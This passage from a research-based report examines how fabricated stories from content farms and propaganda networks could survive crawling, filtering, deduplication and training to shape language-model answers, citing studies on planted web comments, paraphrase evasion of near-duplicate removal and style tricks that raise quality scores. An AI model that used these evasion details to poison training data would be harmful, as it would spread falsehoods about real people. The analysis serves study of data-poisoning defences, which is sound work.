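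The test can also miss claims that a model has learned, because a model can pick up a claim without memorizing the sentences that made it. Llama may have absorbed something from Reliable Russian News that no opening sentence would bring out. Conversely, a model that can reproduce the RT article might still correctly answer a direct question about the laboratories. To find out which answer a model favors, DFRLab would have had to compare the probabilities of the true and false answers, as Churina and colleagues did, but the audit reports no such comparison.

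Common Crawl archives some pages without their article text. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media through websites posing as independent outlets. Many of these websites load their articles with JavaScript, program code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it saves these pages without the articles. DFRLab checked several archived Glassbridge pages and found no article text in any of them. This is a side effect of how the firms built their websites, and nobody appears to have intended it as a safeguard.

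The same domains also carry paid press releases, which do not depend on JavaScript, and Llama memorized some of that text. It reproduced almost verbatim a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary on the Iraq War. When the testers supplied the names of certain companies, it also completed the phone numbers and web addresses from their announcements. These announcements are the closest thing in the audit to text published for money. They suggest that a model can memorize trivial commercial text, although press releases usually appear on many websites at once.

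Content farms build their pages for search engines, so the crawler can probably read their stories. It is much less certain that a model will learn them. A false report about one celebrity, on one or two little-known websites for a few months, is more like a page from Reliable Russian News than like the RT article. A story that many sites copy word for word would be an exception.

### Which news sites keep crawlers out

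The mix of true and false text in the archive also depends on which publishers opt out. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the request, but studies in 2025 found that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, looking for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers, including Common Crawl's CCBot. Both lists of sites came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates the factual accuracy of news outlets.

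| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | 3,369 | 710 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Bar at least one AI crawler from the whole site | 1,908 (60.0%) | 45 (9.1%) |
| Bar CCBot (May 2025) | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Refuse requests from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The 60.0% and 9.1% are shares of the sites with a valid file. The gap is fairly new. In September 2023, shortly after OpenAI announced its own crawler, only 23% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, and fewer than 5% barred CCBot. The share of misinformation sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose only from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025.

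When accurate publishers withdraw, false pages make up a larger part of what is left, even if nobody writes any more of them. With the figures for CCBot, the number of false pages per accurate page would grow by a factor of

(1 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.483) ≈ 1.87

If reputable sites had published ten articles about the drummer and misinformation sites had published two, the crawler could save about five of the reputable articles and both of the false ones. False pages would then be about 29% of the articles saved, compared with 17% of those published. This assumes that sites that block CCBot publish as much as sites that allow it, and that the crawler would otherwise find every page.

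Given the bottom row of the table, the real difference between reputable and misinformation sites in what Common Crawl can collect may be smaller than their robots.txt files suggest. Some sites refuse to send pages to visitors that identify themselves as particular crawlers, even though their robots.txt files don't mention those crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by sending requests under the names of two AI crawlers. About a quarter of the sites in each group refused ClaudeBot, while 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused Anthropic-AI. The researchers did not test CCBot, the name Common Crawl's crawler uses.

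In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined FineWeb, the public training corpus built from Common Crawl. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of its text in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. The decline is consistent with an effect of crawler blocking, but they make no causal claim, and the rest of the web may have grown faster.

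They also found that the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterward, a sign that quality had not fallen overall. But a page can score high without being accurate, and such a classifier probably doesn't give high scores to news about individual people.

Older reporting mostly remains available. In FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those pages. The missing reporting is therefore mainly about recent events, which content farms also write about. A model may be trained on decades of good journalism about the Monkees but not on the 2025 newspaper articles that would contradict a story about Micky Dolenz in the hospital.

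### The missing count of content farms

The misinformation sites in these studies are outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check has found and rated, often because they publish conspiracy theories or political falsehoods. A website registered last month to publish celebrity hoaxes is unlikely to be on its list. Counting such sites in Common Crawl would require an up-to-date list of content-farm domains, and no published estimate seems to have used one.

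The closest attempt also concerns propaganda. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and found 1,966,501 non-English documents for 2024 alone. If that count is accurate, DFRLab's 40,000 English pages would be a small part of the problem.

The total is probably far too high. It includes 879,992 documents for 2020, although DFRLab traces the growth of the network's English site only from 2023. Two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, and established newspapers in both Ukraine and Slovakia have "Pravda" in their names, so the domain list may well have included genuine journalism. Brandizzi also compared the documents with typical propaganda phrases and classified only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

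A count of content farms would have the same problem, because a list of domains doesn't show which stories are false. For example, the archive of a publication that Brown Brothers Media bought could contain years of sound reporting alongside the newer AI-written articles. Someone would have to read a sample of the archived pages and check their claims. The count itself is feasible, because anyone can search Common Crawl's index by domain and investigators have already identified hundreds of content-farm websites.

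Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of the danger to any one person. A hundred pages about the drummer's invented arrest would account for about 1 in every 27 million captures in an average crawl, but they would outnumber the dozen genuine pages about the drummer by eight to one.

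## What training-data filters remove and what they let through

The filters applied to Common Crawl before training discard most pages, but in the best-documented pipelines they measure properties such as length, repetition, language and style, not accuracy.

### The rules in Dolma 3

The Allen Institute for AI built the corpus Dolma 3 to train its Olmo 3 models, and it published the steps in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls between 2013 and 2024. A program called Resiliparse extracted the text, and a series of simple rules then removed about 85% of the documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the share of the starting documents that each rule removed:

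| Rule | What it measures | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length | Whether the text is very short or very long | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Whether the text has enough letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | How much of the text repeats within the page | 12.5% |
| Lines | Lines full of numbers or stock phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
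| Language | The estimated probability that the text is English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Sentences with many capitalized words or suspicious patterns | 3.7% |

A news article and a hoax of a few hundred words should both pass all of these rules. Even AutoBait's slideshows might pass similar rules, such as those in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation or if at least 67% are shorter than 30 characters. If each slide produces a headline and a one-line paragraph, about half the lines end in punctuation and at most half are short, so the page passes both rules.

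The address rule is the only one in the table that depends on the publisher, and it targets spam and adult content. Some developers use broader lists. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model, uses UT1, a blocklist whose categories include fake news. In the *FLUX* (2026) pipeline, however, the full UT1 list removed only 0.26% of the text. A blocklist contains only sites that somebody has already found, so it misses newly registered domains like those of the Cambodia-linked network.

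Filters for offensive language may catch some hoaxes by accident. The original *Dolma* paper (2024) describes two classifiers trained to identify hateful and sexual content. Such classifiers might flag a hostile story about immigrants because of its wording, but they would let through the invented story about Nigel Farage's kindness to dogs.

Developers mostly choose filters by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their scores on standard tests. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models this way. The tests cover common sense, reasoning and school subjects, so developers could not tell from the scores that a filter had missed one false story about a celebrity.

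### Copies of the same story

After applying the rules, Dolma 3's developers removed duplicates. Exact copies accounted for 67% of the remaining documents. To find near-copies, the developers used a measure called Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of five-token sequences in two documents. J is the number of sequences that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The program searches for pairs with a similarity of about 0.80 or more.

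Content farms reuse stories with a different celebrity's name, and whether a deduplication program removes the copies depends partly on how often the name appears. Suppose a story has 500 five-token sequences and mentions the celebrity ten times, by a name that is one token long. Changing the name alters five sequences per mention, or 50 in total, so the two versions share 450 out of 550 sequences and their similarity is 0.82. The program will probably remove one of them. If the story mentions the celebrity 20 times, the versions share 400 out of 600, their similarity falls to 0.67, and the program will probably keep both.

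Even nearly identical versions can escape. To save computation, the developers split the 12.7 billion documents into 32 groups and looked for near-copies only within each group. If documents are spread at random, 50 versions of the 3 a.m. livestream story would end up in about 25 different groups:

32 × (1 − (31/32)^50) ≈ 25

At least one version would survive in each of those groups, so the corpus would contain the false story about roughly 25 celebrities.

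FineWeb's developers first tried removing near-copies across all 96 crawls, which deleted up to 90% of the text from the oldest ones. In one old crawl, the remaining text was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, so they removed near-copies only within each crawl. A long-lived hoax can therefore enter the corpus repeatedly, whereas Dolma 3 would usually include only the latest copy.

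### How often planted comments survive

Graf and colleagues ran planted comments through the Dolma 3 steps. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of getting past each stage:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

For the first factor, the researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl.

The second factor is the chance that the comment appears in the extracted text. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers replaced existing comments in archived copies with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The text extractor Resiliparse kept 71.9% of the pairs.

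The third factor combines three filters. Of the pages with extracted comments, 28.8% passed the blocklists and other simple rules. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, which also requires at least two common English words. Of the rest, 47.1% scored high enough on the quality classifier. The researchers also ran a deduplication step, but it made no difference. Together the three filters let through

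0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

of the pages, and the whole formula gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. One attempt in roughly 750 would succeed.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But the comparison assumes that somebody tries to comment on every page in the archive, and a smaller campaign would place proportionally fewer comments.

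Planting false comments on a page made little difference to whether it passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. When they had a language model repeatedly revise the planted comments in response to the filters' results, the pass rate did not improve significantly.

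In one of these tests, the comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page's quality score was 0.0030, nearly 300 times the minimum of 0.00001 for its topic. The classifier scores the page as a whole, so the surrounding text probably affected the score far more than the comment did.

### When the false story is the whole page

A content farm is certain to place the false story in its own article, so the first factor is 1. But the filters score the false story itself, with no genuine text around it to help it pass. The 0.13% figure therefore does not apply, and researchers would have to measure the other two factors again.

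Some of the differences favor the content farm. Extraction programs try to keep a page's main text, so they are more likely to keep an article than a comment. An English article should also nearly always pass the language filter, which removed most of the comment pages mainly because the web has so many pages in other languages. If the other rates stayed the same, the chance would be

1 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471 ≈ 0.098

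or about 10%. This is only an illustration. Many of the pages behind these rates are probably shop listings, menus and fragments, so an article could do much better on the simple rules, while a classifier that gives news low scores could make it do much worse.

Passing the filters doesn't guarantee that a page will be used in training. *Olmo 3* reports 9.67 billion web documents after deduplication. The developers set the quality threshold so that about 60% would pass, but only 3.15 billion documents, about a third of the total, contributed text to the final training mix. HalfLife doesn't account for selection after the threshold, so it probably overstates the chance that a model trains on a page.

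No one seems to have published a test of these steps on a large sample of fabricated articles from content farms. Such a test would be fairly easy, since the Dolma 3 tools are public and researchers wouldn't need to put anything on the web.

The advertisements beside such articles stay out of the corpus because of how browsers load them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders that JavaScript fills later, and none held a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the ads appeared in separate frames whose contents are not part of the page's text. The little text that did appear came from Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, not from advertisers.

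### What the quality classifiers measure

The quality classifier is the filtering step most likely to separate a hoax from a good article, but developers train it to recognize text that helps a model do well on tests. Two influential classifiers, from FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM (DCLM), define such text differently.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with an emphasis on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to keep only pages scoring at least 3. Training on the filtered pages raised a small model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, from 33% to 37%. The filter discarded about 92% of the original corpus, FineWeb, according to *EngGPT2* (2026).

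*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a simpler classifier that uses single words and pairs of words. The developers trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. The good examples were synthetic instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and the most popular answers from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. The classifier's score measures how closely a document resembles these good examples (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026).

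The two classifiers treat the usual subjects of content farms very differently. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, applied both to the same corpus of 200 billion tokens, keeping the highest-scoring 30 billion each time. They also labeled each page by topic and by format, so one page can count in two rows:

| Kind of page | Share of text before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
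|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Each classifier kept 15% of the text overall. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 3% of entertainment text (0.15 × 1.6 / 8.1), and DCLM's kept about 16%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would therefore probably discard most celebrity hoaxes because of their subject, along with most accurate celebrity news, including reports that contradict the hoaxes.

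DCLM's classifier is harder to predict. It raised the shares of entertainment and politics and nearly tripled the share of creative writing, but cut the share of news articles by more than half. It might therefore remove a hoax written as a news report but keep the same hoax written as a dramatic scene. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories do not capture factual errors, so the table can't show whether either classifier removed more false pages than true ones.

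Quality classifiers can give fluent text low scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested a classifier trained on the same kinds of text as DCLM's. Many of the documents it gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well-formed texts that resembled news articles, including one about companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic, while many of those rated 100% were noise or nonsense. The researchers suggest that news is common among the random web pages used as bad examples in training and rare among the good examples, so the classifier may have learned to associate the news format with low quality.

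Changing a document's style can also raise its score without any change in content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. The model was told to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% to 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted. Average scores rose more on two other educational classifiers.

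The two researchers traced part of the problem to the ratings that the classifiers are trained to reproduce. Three people rated each of 100 documents, given the same instructions as a language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

These results suggest that a fake obituary written like an encyclopedia entry is more likely to pass FineWeb-Edu's filter than a sensational story about a 3 a.m. livestream. A machine-written hoax may also be more likely to pass DCLM's classifier, because a language model wrote many of the examples used to teach it what good text looks like. These studies didn't test that directly.

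Dolma 3's classifier is a variant of DCLM's, with two collections of chatbot conversations among the good examples. Its developers use the scores more leniently. They sort pages into 24 topics, rank them within each topic, discard the lowest 40% and repeat the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. A celebrity hoax is therefore ranked only against other entertainment pages, and an unusually polished one could appear in training several times.

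A stricter threshold would remove more hoaxes but also more of everything else. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes every filtering decision as a trade-off between the quality of the corpus and the amount of text left. Beam's developers set different filters for different subjects and used no quality classifier for mathematics.

### False claims after rewriting and training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removes most strange-looking text but keeps most ordinary false claims. They added text to pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents.

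Paraphrasing may even make a false story look more reliable. It removes the exclamation marks and clumsy wording that might have warned a reader, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's results suggest that the paraphrased version would score higher on an educational classifier.

Graf and colleagues also trained models to see whether such text changes their answers. They mixed statements favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, directly into Dolma 3 web text. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

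In the largest model, this figure was 52.5% without the added text, 63.7% when the added text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%. Adding a hundred times as much text less than doubled the rise from 52.5%.

The effect shrank after instruction tuning, the further training on example conversations that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and it generally shrank more in larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the increase fell from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6 in the largest model and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest. When the added text had no labels such as "Q:" and "A:", the largest model's increase disappeared after tuning.

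This is mildly reassuring about fabricated pages, but even the lowest dose in the experiment repeated each statement many times. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per statement, that is about 10,000 insertions of 40 different statements, or about 260 copies of each. A hoax on one or two websites would appear in the training data far fewer times.

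On the other hand, the web contains a lot of other text about Boeing and Airbus, and hardly any about the jazz drummer. The statements were also opinions about which company is better, and instruction tuning might weaken a general preference more than a specific claim, such as a report of an arrest.

### Labeling pages by source

Instead of discarding doubtful pages, a developer can keep them and label each one with its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) provided early evidence that this might help. They trained models on invented biographies mixed with a much larger amount of junk text. The junk sharply reduced how much the models remembered from the useful biographies, but adding a domain name such as wikipedia.org to the start of the useful text recovered much of the loss. The junk consisted of other biographies, with no false statements about the same people, so the experiment tested memory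 and does not show that labels protect a model from falsehoods.

Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each page's web address in front of its text for most of the training, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. The method sped up training and improved test scores. For example, the address can help a model tell a meme about Apple's Tim Cook from a biography of him.

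In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to reach the average test score that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Labels giving a quality score or a topic did not noticeably speed up training. This weakens the case for marking suspicious pages as low quality, although the researchers measured training speed and general test scores, which are poor evidence of how labels affect a model's belief in false claims.

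Addresses might help against a content farm with thousands of pages, because the model could learn that text from this source often conflicts with text from elsewhere. Experiments by Gao and colleagues with scrambled addresses partly support this idea, indicating that an address works mainly by grouping pages from the same source, so a model doesn't need to recognize the site's name. But a new site with a handful of pages gives a model little to learn from. AutoBait's lapsed domains are a harder case, because the fabricated pages would carry the same address as the previous owner's genuine work.

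Labels can also make a model worse at handling short questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial languages with known rules. With a short prompt, models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden category that a text belonged to. With longer prompts they caught up, and they did better on later tasks. Artificial languages are much simpler than web text, so the result may not hold for chatbots. If it does, it would affect most questions about the drummer, because most people will type a single sentence and give no source.

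## How often a fact must appear before a model learns it

A fabricated story that gets through the filters may still have almost no effect on a model, because language models learn little from facts that appear only a few times. The effect is harder to predict for little-known people such as the jazz drummer. A false story about the drummer may appear too rarely for a model to learn it, but there are also very few accurate pages about the drummer to outweigh it.

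### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how a model's accuracy on trivia questions depends on how many training documents mention both the question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To count such documents, the researchers ran an entity linker, a program that identifies the people, places and things a text mentions, on 2.1 terabytes of training text.

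BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data had around 10 documents counted as relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it had around 10,000. However, when the researchers read 300 of the counted documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten counted documents may include only about three that state the fact.

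People who could read the source text did best on questions about rare facts, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy.

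*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler measure, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Its 14,000 questions covered subjects of widely varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name can be a clue to their country.

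The extra knowledge in larger models was therefore mostly about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also did steadily better on rare facts, but the gains were so slow that they extrapolated BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

### Rare facts in newer models

Later models have learned many rare facts without growing nearly that large. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly overall and 67.4% in the second most obscure tier. Li roughly estimates that it has 5 trillion (5 × 10^12) parameters. The questions differ from those in the earlier studies, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the old forecast looks much too pessimistic.

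The best models still score only about 22% to 28% on the most obscure tier. Half of its questions ask the model to name a little-known computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. The scores are low partly because Li reserved this tier for questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong reference model, had failed. Still, many private people have left much less text on the web than these researchers, who have published papers under their own names.

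The number of documents a model needs to learn a fact varies. In *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026), small models trained on educational web pages were more than twice as accurate when at least 51 documents contained the answer as when only one to five did. But the smallest model, with 561 million parameters, got only about 1% of questions right, and more documents did not help.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the effects of model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. The quality of the answers roughly followed

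quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the data. Because the two logarithms are added, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation among the 16 models the researchers used to fit it, so other factors also matter.

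If the same pattern holds for false claims, larger models will learn them from fewer fabricated pages. A new model that has improved enough to name an obscure researcher's co-author could also learn a false claim that the researcher was arrested.

A subject's popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows about it. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) trained models on a copy of Wikipedia with every person, place and thing labeled. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's page views did. But frequency also left much unexplained. Between checkpoints, one model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

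### How a fact builds up and fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured what a model learns each time a fact appears in its training text. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on its usual text and added 120 passages. The passages were about invented subjects, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, so OLMo could not have learned about them earlier.

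The researchers trained the model on 40 of the passages ten times in identical wording, another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, and another 40 only once. The repeats came 100 training steps apart, and each step used about 4 million tokens. The researchers tracked the probability that the model assigned to the final words of 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came directly from the passages, some reworded them, and others required the model to combine several statements.

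Each exposure raised the log-probability of the right words within about 50 training steps, and then the gain began to fade. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passages and smallest for those that combined statements. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version, but a model that had already trained on more text did not learn new facts any faster.

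To measure forgetting, the researchers calculated the share of the gain that remained:

share retained = (log p now − log p before) / (log p at peak − log p before)

"Before" means before the first exposure, and the peak is the highest log-probability shortly after the last exposure. If the log-probability rises from −8 to −6 and later falls to −7, the model has retained half of the gain.

This share fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the peak grew tenfold. For exact copies, midway through training, the amount was about 0.25, so the model lost about a quarter of its gain between steps 10 and 100 after the peak and took until step 1,000 to lose another quarter.

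By extending this trend, Chang and colleagues estimated how much more text the model could read before the whole gain disappeared. These are the results for reworded sentences, converted from logarithms:

| Text the model had already read | Gain gone after ten exact copies | Gain gone after ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | 72 billion tokens | 275 billion tokens |
| 500 billion tokens | 95 billion tokens | 87 billion tokens |
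| 1.5 trillion tokens | 214 billion tokens | 295 billion tokens |

The figures are rough because the researchers followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. Gains from paraphrases lasted longer than gains from exact copies in two of the three rows. Exact copies produced a larger gain at first, but it faded faster, and by the end of the main test the two had similar effects.

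Forgetting also depends on batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each time it adjusts its weights. When the researchers cut the batch to a sixteenth of its usual size, each exposure to a fact had a larger effect, but they estimated that the model would forget the fact completely dozens of times sooner. Developers generally use very large batches, which should help a model retain facts, including false ones.

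Chang and colleagues hypothesize that there is a "learnability threshold", a maximum gap between exposures to a fact. If the gap is longer, the model loses what it gained from each exposure before the next, and never learns the fact however long training lasts. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. The researchers expect the threshold to differ from one kind of fact to another.

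### One story on sixty websites

Suppose 60 websites publish the story about the drummer's arrest, and a developer trains a model on 6 trillion tokens in random order. If the websites use identical text, deduplication may leave a single copy, which the model will see once. If each website has a language model rewrite the story thoroughly, all 60 versions may remain. The model being trained would then see one about every 100 billion tokens on average. That interval is close to several of the estimates in the table, so some of the gain from one version might last until the next.

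If the filters remove all but ten of the rewritten versions, the average gap grows to 600 billion tokens, longer than any estimate in the table. On this evidence, a model like OLMo would probably not learn the story. But random order also produces some short gaps, and if the story appears several times near the end of training, the model has less time to forget it.

A much larger model may need fewer exposures. The RT article that Llama 3.1 405B memorized can't show how many, because the number of copies in its training data is unknown.

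Rewriting a false story therefore gets more versions of it past deduplication, and the model may also retain paraphrases longer. The publishers in Vietnam who change a celebrity's name in a template get only part of this benefit, because most of their versions are about different people.

### Copying a sentence and answering a question

A model that can continue a fabricated article word for word has memorized the text. But it will mislead the festival organizer only if it also repeats the article's claim when answering a question that isn't in the article.

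Exact repetition makes word-for-word copying more likely but isn't necessary. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that when the model Comma generated text without a prompt, 40% of the passages it copied from its training data had openings that appeared there at least 100 times, but 18% had openings that appeared only once. Far more of the web's text appears once than a hundred times, so a model is still unlikely to copy any particular unrepeated page.

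A model can also keep a preference for a statement that it no longer uses in its answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a small model one fact after another. In 54 cases where the training had repeated the same statements, the model eventually failed every test question about the fact, but in the median case it kept 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability. A developer who tests a model only by asking it questions could therefore conclude that a false story is gone when much of its effect remains.

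Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested the same distinction in much larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text that led up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model also correctly answered four separate questions, two of which reversed the direction of the fact. For example, a model might have to name the venue of the band Oasis's first concert, and also the band that first played there.

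GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall roughly 25% to 33%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how much this depends on popularity:

| | Least-viewed fifth of articles | Most-viewed fifth of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

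The model had stored almost as many of the rare facts as the popular ones, but it recalled the rare ones less reliably. Reasoning before answering helped most with the rare facts. A chatbot could therefore leave the false claim that the drummer was arrested out of a quick answer but repeat it after reasoning for longer. The study didn't test false claims, and even its least-viewed subjects appear in Wikipedia, which developers often deliberately include in training data.

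### A private person and a senator

As an illustration, suppose that 60 fabricated pages about a person's arrest enter a training corpus, and that all pages are equally long. If the person is a private citizen with 20 accurate pages, the false pages make up

60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

of the text about that person. If the person is a senator with 100,000 accurate pages, the share is

60 / (60 + 100,000) ≈ 0.06%

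The share is about 1,250 times as large for the private citizen. This does not mean that the model is 1,250 times as likely to believe the story, or that it will repeat the story in 75% of its answers about the private citizen.

Most pages about a person are irrelevant to any particular claim about them. The private citizen's 20 accurate pages may be sports results and a staff directory, with no mention of the police. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents about the subject alone did not predict accuracy. In both versions of the illustration, 60 pages connect the person with an arrest.

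The senator's advantage more likely comes from pages that contradict the story. Hardly anyone publishes an article saying that police have never arrested a particular private citizen. Experiments that train models on both true and false versions of a claim test the effect of contradiction more directly.

Even when a model has learned two accounts, it may give only one of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts with several documented accounts. GPT-5.5 gave at least one account about 97% of the time, but gave all of them only about 50% of the time. A model that has learned both the fraud story and the drummer's denial might therefore give a user only the story.

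Gottesman and colleagues placed false statements, such as "The capital of France is Rome", in a model's prompt. The model repeated the false answer most often when the true answer had rarely appeared with the subject in training. This suggests that a well-documented fact is harder to displace, but the result is more relevant to retrieval than to training because the false statements were in the prompt.

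Wording probably matters as well. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the model did better when the passages more often named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or description. They couldn't make this comparison for the rarest facts, because all the relevant passages used explicit names. Content farms tend to repeat a person's full name to attract search traffic, which may make their stories easier to learn.

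A model may need fewer pages to learn a false claim if the claim is plausible. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often fall back on the most common answer, such as "red" when asked about a color. A fabricated page that says a drummer was born in New York may therefore only need to strengthen a guess the model would already have made. The model would have to learn a bizarre claim almost entirely from the fabricated pages.

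### Why researchers avoid real private people

No published study seems to have trained a model on invented claims about real private people and then measured its answers. The experiments use made-up subjects or public figures. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write their fictional passages and told it to avoid anything potentially harmful. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) used false profiles of real public figures, but the researchers put the profiles in prompts and did not train a model on them.

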